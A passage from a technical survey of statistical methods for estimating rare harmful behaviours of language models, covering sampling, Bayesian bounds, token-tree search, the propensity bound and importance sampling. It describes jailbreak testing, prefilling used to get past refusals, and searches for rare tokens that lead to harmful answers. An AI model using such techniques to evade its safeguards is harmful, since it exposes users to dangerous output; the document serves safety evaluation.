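Suppose the evaluator can sample a fixed total of $T = nk$ outputs, and adding new prompts takes no extra resources. The variance is $(kV_b + V_w)/T$, which is smallest at $k = 1$. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) concludes from the same formula that the evaluator should use as many prompts as possible and sample each one once.

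Good prompts are rarely free, since someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues add a cost $c_p$ for each prompt and $c_g$ for each output. For a total budget $n(c_p + kc_g)$, the variance is proportional to

$$\left(V_b + \frac{V_w}{k}\right)(c_p + k c_g),$$

and setting its derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_w}{V_b}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}.$$

For the programming problems studied, five runs per problem would be best if adding a new problem took the same resources as about 88 runs. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14 percent for the median model. These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably increase the variance that repetition can remove.

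Repeated sampling is also needed to estimate $\rho$. One output per prompt isn't enough to separate $V_b$ from $V_w$, so Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three outputs per prompt. An evaluator who wants to find the worst prompt, or the share of prompts with failure rates above a threshold, needs many outputs per prompt, because a single output can't distinguish a prompt that fails 1 percent of the time from one that fails 40 percent of the time.

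The number of outputs can vary by prompt. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes Neyman allocation, a standard survey sampling method that gives each prompt samples in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. Since the standard deviations are unknown, a small first round of sampling estimates them. This works well for common behaviours but badly for rare ones. If a prompt's class probability is one in 1,000, a first round of ten outputs will contain no outputs in the class 99 percent of the time. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the prompt gets no further samples.

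### What a single greedy output hides

Many evaluations judge only the greedy output for each prompt instead of sampling repeatedly. The greedy output is the same on every run, which is easily mistaken for precision. Miller shows that when a model answers true-or-false questions with one token, lowering the temperature to zero turns each probability of a right answer into 0 or 1, depending on whether it is below or above one half. If the probabilities are spread evenly between one third and one, the true average is 67 percent but the greedy score is 75 percent. By the same arithmetic, a model that gives a harmful one-token answer 40 percent of the time on every prompt has a greedy rate of zero.

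The consequences are serious for unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private data or a copyrighted book. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) replaces the greedy check with four measures computed from sampled outputs. Each measure holds at a confidence level the evaluator chooses and requires no assumption about the shape of the output distribution.

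The binary measure applies when an output either leaks the information or doesn't. It is the upper Clopper-Pearson limit with the whole error allowance $\alpha$ on one side, $B(1-\alpha;\, c+1,\, k-c)$. The general measure applies when leakage is a score between 0 and 1, such as the overlap between the output and the original text. If $F_k(x)$ is the share of sampled outputs that score at most $x$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$

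$$\Pr(\text{score} > x) \;\le\; 1 - F_k(x) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2k}} \quad \text{for every } x \text{ at once.}$$

The other two are upper bounds on the mean and the standard deviation of the score, which follow from the same inequality.

Scholten and colleagues used 1,024 outputs per question and $\alpha = 0.01$. If none leaks, the binary bound is 0.45 percent, but the general bound can't go below 4.7 percent. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 leak-free outputs with the binary bound and 2.3 million with the general one. Fixing a threshold in advance and counting the outputs above it is therefore much better for rare leaks.

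They tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, counting an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. The greedy outputs indicated that the model had forgotten. Under sampling, the upper bound on the leak probability exceeded 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions. With 1,024 outputs, a bound that high requires around 80 leaks, so the model leaked repeatedly on those questions. On TOFU, a test with invented authors, pairs of unlearning methods with the same greedy score on a question had very different distributions of sampled scores. For two of the methods, the greedy score matched the average sampled score, but the sampled scores varied widely around it. Sampling also raised the measured toxicity of three small language models on 100 harmful requests.

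The evidence clearly supports the claim that a greedy test can miss leaks. It is weaker for the paper's stronger claim that plain sampling recovers most or all of the supposedly forgotten information, since most of the Harry Potter questions had bounds below 10 percent. The guarantee also applies to each question separately. With 100 questions and $\alpha = 0.01$, up to one of the bounds will be too low on average. Dividing $\alpha$ by 100 would make all the bounds hold together with at least 99 percent confidence, and would only double the bound for a question with no leaks in its samples, to 0.9 percent.

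Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, object that measuring leakage per output ignores how it mounts up when a user keeps trying. This isn't much of an objection to the binary measure, because a bound on $p$ also bounds $1-(1-p)^m$, the chance of at least one leak in $m$ tries. Their estimator is useful all the same. Putting $\hat p$ into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average, and they instead compute the chance that $m$ outputs picked at random from the $k$ drawn include a leak:

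$$1 - \binom{k-c}{m} \Big/ \binom{k}{m}.$$

With 2 leaks in 200 outputs, this estimator gives a 54 percent chance of at least one leak in 64 tries, while the simple formula gives 47 percent. Leakage rose sharply with the number of tries for almost every unlearning method they tested.

One of their examples shows why such tests need a comparison. The question is which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel in Poland, and the answer is 669. Several unlearned models gave this answer at least once in 64 samples, but so did the model labelled "Retrain", the usual name in this field for a model trained without the text in question. A model can guess the answer given enough tries, so the concern is how far an unlearned model's probability of giving it exceeds that of a model that never saw the information.

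### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the evaluator believes about $p$ before sampling, and updates it with the data. The convenient choice is a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. After $c$ cases in $k$ outputs, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

$$\mathrm{Beta}(a + c,\; b + k - c),$$

so the prior acts like $a$ imaginary cases and $b$ imaginary non-cases. The evaluator can then say that $p$ lies below some limit with 95 percent probability, given the prior. A confidence interval doesn't allow that statement, since its 95 percent describes how often the procedure succeeds.

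With 10 cases in 10,000 outputs, the choice of prior barely matters. A prior with $a = b = 0.5$ gives a 95 percent range of 0.00051 to 0.0018, almost the same as Clopper-Pearson. The choice matters a lot when there are no cases, as the table shows for 3,000 outputs under four priors.

| Prior | Average estimate of $p$ | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), all values equally likely | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
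| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1), most weight near 0 and 1 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 5,200 |
| Beta(1, 1,000,000) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 335,000 |

The uniform prior reproduces the rule of three. The last prior amounts to assuming a million clean outputs before drawing any. Its upper limit was already 1 in 334,000, and the 3,000 real outputs barely lowered it. A Bayesian bound far below $3/k$ after a clean test comes mostly from the prior, so anyone who reports one should say where the prior came from.

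*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt its own prior and posterior, then combines the posteriors into a summary the evaluator chooses, such as the average, the worst prompt or the number of prompts above a threshold. The latest version applies this to four benchmarks, all at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.9.

On GAIA, a set of questions that require web search, a single greedy run by GPT-5.4 nano passed 17 of 27 questions, or 63 percent. The posterior average pass rate was 54 percent, and most likely only 6 questions had a pass rate above 90 percent. Kher and colleagues take the gap between 17 and 6 as a sign that a single run overstates reliability, but the two numbers measure different things, since a question with a 60 percent pass rate will usually pass a single run. The fair comparison is between 63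 and 54 percent, and on 27 questions a gap of that size could be luck.

The case for repeated runs is stronger on the other benchmarks. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano appeared about equal overall on MT-Bench, where a judge preferred GPT-4o mini on about half of 80 prompts. In repeated runs, GPT-4o mini won more than 75 percent of the time on 23 of the prompts, and GPT-4.1 nano did so on about 20 others. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, GPT-5.4 mini failed 4 of 15 tasks in a greedy run but solved two of those four in at least 10 of 15 sampled runs.

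GPT-4o mini received 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, each with an instruction to begin the reply with "Sure, here is". It refused nearly all of them almost every time. Yet with 90 percent probability, it refused at least one of them less than 2 percent of the time. Sending each request once can show that the model fails to refuse some request, but not whether it fails on one try in fifty or on nearly every try.

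The prior also affects these estimates. With five outputs per request, changing the prior from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1) changed the error in the estimated number of requests with a refusal rate above 95 percent by about 60 out of 100, because five refusals out of five give a 26 percent probability that the refusal rate is above 95 percent under the first prior and 89 percent under the second. Small samples are not enough to establish whether a model refuses reliably, and an evaluator using a Bayesian analysis will see this only by trying more than one prior.

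The evaluator can also use the posteriors to choose where to sample next. After each output, the method of Kher and colleagues picks the prompt where one more output is expected to reduce the uncertainty in the final count the most. A posterior remains valid under this adaptive choice, whereas the Clopper-Pearson guarantee assumes a sample size fixed beforehand. Compared with sampling every prompt equally, the method needed 43 to 44 percent fewer outputs on the two agent benchmarks and less than half as many on MT-Bench. On JailbreakBench, with the threshold at a 95 percent refusal rate, it did not reduce the number of outputs, because nearly every request needed the same long run of refusals to show that its refusal rate was above the threshold.

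## Computing or bounding the probability from the model's own token probabilities

An evaluator who can read a language model's token probabilities can calculate exactly how likely the model is to produce any given text, including texts that have never appeared in a sample. Counting sampled outputs makes no use of these probabilities. Anyone can read them for a model whose weights are public, but companies that sell access to a model usually reveal the probabilities of only a few tokens, or none.

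### Reading only the first token

The method that needs the least computation runs the model for a single step. Researchers who use multiple-choice tests often compare the probabilities that the reply begins with "A", "B", "C" or "D" and take the most probable letter as the model's answer. This needs no sampling and no judge. But the probability that a reply begins with "A" can differ from the probability that it chooses option A, because a reply can choose A with other opening words ("Sure, the answer is A") or begin with "A" without choosing it ("A possible answer could be C").

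Suppose a reply begins with "The" 90 percent of the time, with "C" 6 percent and with "A" 4 percent. The first-token method picks C. But if 80 percent of the replies that begin with "The" go on to choose A, and every reply that begins with "A" or "C" chooses that option, the probability that the model chooses A is 0.04 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.76.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's most probable first letter differs from the choice it makes in its greedy text. They asked six instruction-trained models 414 survey questions on public issues, ten times each with the options in a different order. The first letter and the text disagreed 66.2 percent of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13.3 percent for Llama 2 70B. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, they disagreed 51.4 and 13.2 percent of the time. The first-token method also understated the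 7B model's accuracy on MMLU, at 34.9 percent against 41.0 percent for its text answers.

Refusals caused much of the disagreement. Llama 2 7B refused about half of the survey questions, and a refusal in words contains no answer letter. The format of the prompt mattered too. When the instructions included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method had Llama 2 70B choosing C about 85 percent of the time, while its text answers were spread more evenly. These models are old and the disagreement was smaller in larger models, so the rates are out of date. The mismatch remains, though, because a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it answers doesn't give its answer in the first token.

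A later remedy is to write the start of the reply for the model. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, began each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and read the probabilities of the next token. Average accuracy over 14 benchmarks rose for all eight open models they tested, by 1.8 points (Ministral-8B) to 25.9 points (Gemma-2-9B). Gemma-2-9B went from 33.9 to 72.1 percent on MMLU, so its plain first-token score had reflected how it phrases replies more than what it knows. Accuracy did fall on some individual benchmarks. Gemma-7B, for example, dropped from 77.5 to 64.3 percent on a set of stories about moral choices.

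For a propensity, prefilling creates a problem that it doesn't create for a knowledge test. Let $B$ be a set of non-overlapping beginnings, one of which every reply must have. Then

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_{b \in B} P(C(b) \mid x)\, P(A \mid x, b),$$

where $C(b)$ is, as before, the set of texts that begin with $b$. Prefilling measures $P(A \mid x, b)$ for one beginning and leaves out how likely the model is to write that beginning itself. If a model refuses a question 99 times in 100 and otherwise answers A, a prefilled reply may give A a probability near 1, when the class probability is 0.01. Safety researchers in fact knew prefilling first as an attack, a way to get a model past its refusal.

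### Generation as a tree

To compute the class probability without sampling any part of a reply, an evaluator has to work through the model's possible replies, which form a tree. The root is the prompt, and each branch is a possible next token with its probability. Each node is the beginning of a reply, and its probability is the product of the probabilities on the branches that lead to it. The leaves are the finished outputs.

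Suppose an evaluator has explored part of the tree. Let $H$ be the total probability of the leaves found so far that belong to the class, and let $U$ be the total probability of the branches nobody has followed. Then

$$H \;\le\; P(A \mid x) \;\le\; H + U.$$

The leaves don't overlap, so adding the probabilities of those in the class gives a lower bound. Adding the probability of all unexplored outputs gives an upper bound, since at most all of them belong to the class. Unlike the Clopper-Pearson limits, these bounds have no confidence level and are certain to hold for the stated settings and the judge's labels.

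Suppose a model controls a door that should stay shut, and its replies are always two tokens long. The class is the set of replies that open the door.

| First token | Second token | Probability of the reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Door" (0.90) | "stays" (0.96) | 0.864 | shut |
| "Door" | "opens" (0.03) | 0.027 | open |
| "Door" | anything else (0.01) | 0.009 | unexplored |
| "Opening" (0.07) | "now" (0.80) | 0.056 | open |
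| "Opening" | "refused" (0.15) | 0.0105 | shut |
| "Opening" | anything else (0.05) | 0.0035 | unexplored |
| anything else (0.03) | | 0.03 | unexplored |

The greedy output is "Door stays", which is harmless. An evaluator who has followed only the "Door" branch knows that the probability of opening the door lies between 0.027 and 0.136. Following the "Opening" branch as well adds 0.056 to the lower bound and leaves a probability of 0.0425 unexplored, so the probability of opening the door lies between 0.083 and 0.1255. To narrow the interval much further, the evaluator would have to explore the many unlikely first tokens, whose probabilities total 0.03.

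When the beginning of an output already determines whether the output belongs to the class, as with a banned word, the evaluator can count that beginning's whole probability without examining its continuations. Beaver, a verification tool, computes upper and lower bounds on the probability for requirements of this sort, such as that the output must not contain an email address from a leaked collection. It also counts the prompts on which a model is provably at risk.

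For long replies, the upper bound is hard to keep low. If an evaluator follows 99 percent of the probability at each step, 92 percent remains after eight tokens and only 13 percent after 200, so the upper bound can't be below 87 percent, the share left unexplored. The lower bound is also hard to raise. In the first section's example of a predictable chatbot, a typical 200-token output had a probability of about 1.5 in $10^{16}$. At that rate, an evaluator would need to find nearly 70 trillion harmful leaves to prove that the class has a probability of at least 1 percent. Trees therefore work best for short replies, for memorised text, and for classes where the first few tokens settle whether a reply belongs.

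### Following only the probable branches

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a tool that builds trees of tokens. At each node, it keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$, up to a maximum of $k$ tokens. The remaining probability goes to a dead end. The tool doesn't rescale the probabilities of the tokens it keeps, so each path retains its true probability under the model. A model checker, a program that calculates how likely a random process is to reach a given state, then adds up the path probabilities.

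Even a short tree can take hours to build. Gross and colleagues computed how likely several models were to continue "The player won because" with five tokens that leaned male or female, using $\alpha = 0.8$ and $k = 15$. For Mistral-7B, the tree had about 255,000 nodes and took more than six hours to build and about seven more to check. The probabilities were 0.0365 for male and 0.0030 for female. These are exact for the reduced tree but only lower bounds for the model. Keeping 80 percent at each of five steps guarantees only $0.8^5$, or 33 percent, of the total probability, so the unexplored part could be large enough to reverse the comparison.

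The method did much better on a famous passage. Given the opening words of Nabokov's *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a probability of at least 0.33 of producing five tokens very close to the original continuation, and Gemma-2B had a probability of at least 0.06. Each tree had fewer than 2,000 nodes and took a couple of minutes, because a model that has memorised a passage puts most of its probability on a few branches.

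Kapoor and colleagues cut the tree in the same way for the harmful requests described in the first section, and had a model judge label the leaves. They set $\alpha = 0.99$ and $k = 2$ and stopped after eight tokens, so a tree has at most 256 leaves and takes at most 255 next-token calculations, far fewer than 100 sampled replies would take. The probability of a harmful leaf was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for both Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B, though every greedy output was harmless.

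Kapoor and colleagues guarantee that a tree $L$ tokens deep covers at least $\alpha^L$ of the model's probability, which here is $0.99^8$, or about 0.92. If this held, Mistral's true figure would lie between 0.211 and 0.288, and no other model's could exceed about 0.081. Mistral would certainly be the worst of the four, but the order of the other three would remain unknown, because 0.002 and 0.004 are both much smaller than the 0.077 that the trees could miss.

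But the guarantee holds only if the cap of two tokens never leaves a node with less than 99 percent of the probability, a demanding condition that Kapoor and colleagues point out. In the measurements of Gross and colleagues, the three most probable tokens held about 90 percent on average for the Gemma models, and Llama 2 needed more than three tokens to reach that share. If two tokens held 90 percent at each step, eight steps would cover only 43 percent. Instruction-trained models are more predictable than this at the start of a refusal, so the real coverage is probably higher, but $\alpha$ no longer gives it. The evaluator can get the exact coverage by adding up the probabilities of all the leaves, including the harmless ones, and should report that sum beside every figure of this kind.

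Stopping at eight tokens also changes the class of outputs being measured. Eight tokens are enough to begin complying with a request but seldom enough to do any harm, so the judge is labelling only the opening of a reply. The model might still refuse after starting to comply, or comply after starting to refuse. The 0.211 is therefore a lower bound on the probability of an opening that the judge calls harmful, and not strictly a bound on the probability of a harmful full-length answer.

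To test whether the openings predict the full answers, Kapoor and colleagues drew 100 outputs from each model for each of 540 prompts, which put 30 of the requests into 18 stock jailbreak wordings. A different judge labelled the outputs. The rank correlation between the tree's figure and the sampled rate ran from 0.53 for Llama to 0.73 for the larger Qwen model. Some of the disagreement is sampling error, since a rate based on 100 outputs can have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Correlations of this size make the tree a useful way to choose which prompts to sample heavily, and it takes little compute. But its output shouldn't be reported as a probability for full replies, because a measure can rank prompts well and still be wrong by a large factor on all of them.

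### Searching for the harmful branches

A tree that keeps only probable branches will almost inevitably miss a rare class. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) drops the tree's upper bound and uses the whole search budget to raise the lower one. It considers only classes in which a harmful beginning makes the whole output harmful, whatever follows.

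Their search needs some idea of which branches lead to harm, and it takes this from the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt from an unrestricted model, average the activations for each group and take the difference, which gives a direction $v$ associated with harm. Each beginning $y$ then gets a score:

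$$f(y) = \left( \frac{b}{|y|} + \sum_{l} \cos\big(v, r_l(y)\big) \right) p(y \mid x).$$

Here $r_l(y)$ is the activation at layer $l$, the cosine measures how closely its direction matches $v$, and $b/|y|$ is a bonus that raises the scores of short beginnings so that the search can explore them before they look harmful. The search repeatedly takes the beginning with the highest score, computes its most probable next tokens and has the judge check each extended beginning. If one is harmful, the search adds its probability to the lower bound and stops exploring that branch. This uses half of the budget, and the other half is used to extend the most promising beginnings, each time with the most probable token. A poor direction $v$ wastes the budget but doesn't invalidate the bound, because the search only adds the probabilities of harmful branches.

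The table shows results at temperature 1. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total.

| Model and request | Top-k setting | Harmful share in plain sampling | Clopper-Pearson interval (95%) | Lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, a dangerous recipe | 10 | 0 | 0 to 5.2% | $4.3 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Phi-4, the same recipe for a stated lawful use | 10 | 0 | 0 to 26.4% | $2.3 \times 10^{-14}$ |
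| Llama 3.1 8B, a dangerous recipe | 10 | 0 | 0 to 6.4% | $1.3 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a dangerous recipe | 20 | 0 | 0 to 6.8% | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ways to commit a robbery | 10 | 8.6% | 2.4 to 20.7% | $4.2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Llama 3.1 8B, software for hacking | 20 | 10% | 2.7 to 23.5% | $5.7 \times 10^{-16}$ |

The first row shows the method at its best. A budget of 1,000 tokens allows only about 70 short replies. None of them was harmful, so sampling showed only that the probability was probably below about 5 percent. The search proved that it was at least 4 in 10 million. If that were the true value, sampling would need more than two million replies on average to find a harmful one.

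The last two rows show why the first should not be read that way. In both, sampling found harmful replies easily, yet the bound from the search was below even the bottom of the sampling interval, by a factor of millions in one case and tens of trillions in the other. A thousand tokens cover few branches, and the probability of a harmful reply is spread over many different beginnings. So 4 in 10 million is a valid lower bound, but the search gives no evidence against a real probability of 1 percent.

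The judge in all six rows was a word list, which counted a reply as harmful once it contained a listed term such as the name of an ingredient. This suits the method because later text can't change the verdict. But the bound then applies to all replies containing a listed term, and some of these are harmless. For example, one flagged reply listed the dangerous substance, under another name, as its first ingredient. The bound also leaves out harmful replies that use none of the listed terms.

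The bound also depends on the top-k setting, because the search calculates its probabilities under top-k sampling and the bound is for a model that runs with this truncation. Rescaling after truncation makes every remaining token more probable. If the top ten tokens held 90 percent of the probability at each step, rescaling would multiply the probability of a ten-token beginning by about 2.9, and a valid bound under truncation could then exceed the true class probability under full sampling. For Llama 3.1 8B, increasing k from 10 to 20 raised the bound more than ten-billionfold. Part of that may be a real difference, if the harmful replies need a token that ranks between 11th and 20th, and part may be luck in the search.

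A lower bound of 2 in $10^{14}$ is of little use. A model that samples from its full probabilities gives every finite text some chance, so we already knew the probability was above zero. If 2 in $10^{14}$ were the exact value, a service that answered this prompt a billion times a day would wait over a century, on average, to see one harmful reply. But the sampling interval for the same prompt extends to 26 percent, and the bound doesn't exclude any of it. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that the harmful replies they found show the model can't be certified as safe. That follows only if the standard is a probability of exactly zero, which no model can meet under full sampling.

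The replies the search finds are more useful than the number. In one experiment, the search found an odd token that the model regularly ranked among its ten most probable but rarely sampled, and after that token the model gave harmful answers. Once developers know about a weakness like this, they can train the model against it.

### The propensity bound

Adding up the probabilities of individual replies fails when the replies are long, because each one is so improbable. Comparing two models avoids this, because the ratio of their probabilities for the same reply need not be tiny. For example, if the model under test gives a harmful reply a probability of $10^{-60}$, and a second model that readily writes such replies gives it $10^{-58}$, the ratio is 1 in 100.

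The non-profit research lab Transluce used such ratios to build the PRopensity BOund (PRBO), introduced in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). According to the lab's summary on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, PRBO gives a lower bound on how often and how much a model's responses meet criteria written in ordinary language.

Let $p$ be the model under test and $q$ the second model, usually called the proposal. Let $s(y)$ be the judge's score for the output $y$, from 0 to 1. The average score under $p$ is the class probability if the judge gives only 0 or 1. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns it into an average over outputs from the proposal:

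$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, s(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[ \frac{p(y \mid x)\, s(y)}{q(y \mid x)} \right].$$

Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Taking logarithms of both sides therefore gives

$$\log \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, s(y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[ \log s(y) + \log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y \mid x) \big].$$

The right-hand side is the bound. To estimate it, an evaluator samples from the proposal, has the judge score each output, and computes that output's probability under both models. This doesn't require the behaviour to appear in any sample from $p$.

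With a judge that gives only 0 or 1, a single output outside the class ruins the bound, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The evaluator can drop such outputs and add $\log r$ to the average, where $r$ is the share of the proposal's outputs that belong to the class. Another way is to use a graded score. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) restates the bound with a weighted score $\lambda S(x,y)$ in place of $\log s(y)$. This version bounds the logarithm of the average of $e^{\lambda S}$, which is not a class probability. If $S$ is 1 for members of the class and 0 for everything else, that average is $1 + P(A \mid x)(e^{\lambda} - 1)$, and a bound of $\beta$ on its logarithm implies

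$$P(A \mid x) \ge \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{e^{\lambda} - 1},$$

which says nothing unless $\beta$ is positive.

How loose is the bound? Take a 0-or-1 judge and a proposal that always stays inside the class, and let $p_A(y) = p(y \mid x)/P(A \mid x)$ be the model's own distribution over the outputs in the class. Substituting this into the bound gives

$$\text{PRBO} = \log P(A \mid x) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_A),$$

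where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when they are identical. The bound is exact when the proposal writes harmful replies in the same proportions as the model under test would on the rare occasions when it writes them.

Suppose the class has two outputs, with probabilities 0.009 and 0.001 under $p$, so the class probability is 0.01. A proposal that picks them 90 and 10 percent of the time gives a ratio of 0.01 for both, so the bound is 0.01. A proposal that picks each half the time gives ratios of 0.018 and 0.002. The bound is then their geometric mean, 0.006, because it averages the logarithms of the ratios. A proposal that always picks the rarer output gives a bound of 0.001.

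The gap can become very large for long outputs because small differences at each token add up. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 200 tokens, which makes the bound about 22,000 times too low. The expectation also has to be estimated from a finite sample, so a reported value can exceed the true probability by chance, which can't happen with the sum over a tree.

Transluce wanted the bound mainly to guide its search for prompts that bring out a given behaviour. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann explains that the lab's researchers train other models to write these prompts, and that for very rare behaviours the reward is too sparse to learn from. The bound provides a smoother reward. With it, the trained models found ordinary-seeming prompts on which open models encouraged self-harm. A loose bound is less of a problem in search than in a published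 probability, but it can still mislead, because it can rise when a prompt makes the model's harmful replies more like the proposal's without making them more frequent. The prompt with the higher bound therefore isn't necessarily worse. A high bound also doesn't show how often real users write anything like the prompt, which Schwettmann treats as a separate problem.

In the two-output example, the ordinary average of 0.018 and 0.002 is 0.01, the exact class probability, even though the proposal's proportions were wrong. Averaging the ratios before taking any logarithm, which statisticians call importance sampling, thus removes the looseness. However, a few very large ratios can dominate the estimate.

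## Estimating rare classes by importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the probability that a model produces a rare class of outputs. It draws outputs from a second model, the proposal, that produces the class often, and corrects for the difference between the two models. For a class with a probability of 1 in 10,000, this can cut the number of outputs needed from millions to hundreds. The estimate can also be several times too low even when the usual checks show no problem.

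### The reweighting identity

The method uses the same identity as the propensity bound. If $p$ is the model under test and $q$ the proposal, then

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_{y \in A} q(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\,w(y)\,\mathbf{1}_A(y)\,\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_A(y)$ is 1 if $y$ belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. The ratio $w(y)$ is the importance weight. If the proposal writes a certain reply 1,000 times as often as the model under test, each appearance of that reply counts as one thousandth of a case. The evaluator draws $k$ outputs from the proposal, has a judge label them, computes the probability of each one under both models, and averages:

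$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w(y_i)\,\mathbf{1}_A(y_i).$$

The average of this estimate over many runs is exactly $P(A \mid x)$, as long as the proposal can produce every member of the class that the model under test can produce. How well $\hat P$ works in a single run depends on its variance, which is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{1}{k}\left( \sum_{y \in A} \frac{p(y \mid x)^2}{q(y \mid x)} - P(A \mid x)^2 \right).$$

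By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum in the bracket is at least $P(A \mid x)^2$, with equality only when $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)/P(A \mid x)$ for every member of the class. This ideal proposal is $p_A$ from the previous section, the model's distribution over the outputs in the class. Every weight then equals $P(A \mid x)$, so one output gives the exact answer. But computing those weights requires already knowing the class probability, and drawing from $p_A$ by running the model and keeping only the members of the class takes as many runs as plain sampling.

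An imperfect proposal can still work well. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 10,000, and half of the proposal's outputs belong to the class, with its members in the right proportions. Every member then has the weight 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Among 500 outputs, about 250 belong to the class, give or take 11, so the estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 percent of the true probability. Plain sampling needs about 500 cases to reach that precision, which takes about five million outputs.

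The proportions matter as much as the frequency. By Jensen's inequality, the variance formula implies

$$\left(\frac{\mathrm{SE}(\hat P)}{P(A \mid x)}\right)^2 \ge \frac{e^{\mathrm{KL}(p_A \| q)} - 1}{k},$$

where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time from the ideal proposal to the actual one. In the example the divergence is the logarithm of 2, and the two sides are equal. For plain sampling, where $q$ is the model itself, it is the logarithm of $1/P(A \mid x)$, or 9.2 for a class of 1 in 10,000. A proposal helps only if its divergence is smaller than that. Long outputs make this hard. With a divergence of 10, as in the previous section's 200-token example, an evaluator would need at least 2.2 million outputs for a 10 percent error, while plain sampling would need one million.

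### When the proposal misses part of the class

Suppose the same model gives a harmful answer in plain prose 2 times in 100,000 and as a fictional dialogue 8 times in 100,000, so the class probability is still 1 in 10,000. The proposal produces harmful prose half the time, but harmful dialogue only once in 10,000 outputs. In 95 percent of runs with 500 outputs, no dialogue turns up. The estimate is then about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true value, and the standard error computed from the sample is still only 4.5 percent of the estimate. In most of the other runs, one dialogue turns up with a weight of 0.8, and the estimate jumps to about 16 in 10,000, sixteen times the true value. The average over all runs is correct, but an evaluator who runs the procedure once will probably report the low estimate with a misleadingly small standard error. If the proposal never produced dialogues, the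 estimate would settle at 2 in 100,000 however many outputs the evaluator drew.

The standard diagnostic, the effective sample size, doesn't catch this. It is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$, which equals the number of outputs when all the weights are the same and falls towards one when a single weight dominates. In the runs without dialogues, the 250 prose answers have equal weights, so their effective sample size is 250. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) points out that a large value shows only that the weights aren't strongly concentrated. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) tested the formula on pairs of bell curves. The formula overestimated the true effective sample size when the curves had different centres, and the error grew as they moved apart.

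Estimating the variance from the same outputs is no safer. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that a test based on the estimated variance will probably indicate success by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however different the two distributions are. So a small estimated variance, though necessary for an accurate answer, doesn't guarantee one.

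A better check computes the weights of harmful outputs from a source other than the proposal, such as a tree search or an earlier round of plain sampling. In the example, a single dialogue from such a source would reveal the gap, because its weight would be 20,000 times that of the prose answers. This check can only find gaps that the other source covers.

### Harmful requests to five open models

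Angell, Singhal and colleagues have run the most complete test of importance sampling on harmful outputs of modern chatbots. The first section gave their plain-sampling results for two models on 313 harmful requests, and the table adds the other three models.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
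| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models can change with the number of tries per request. Llama-3.1-8B at first answered fewer of the requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but it answered more once each request had over 1,000 tries.

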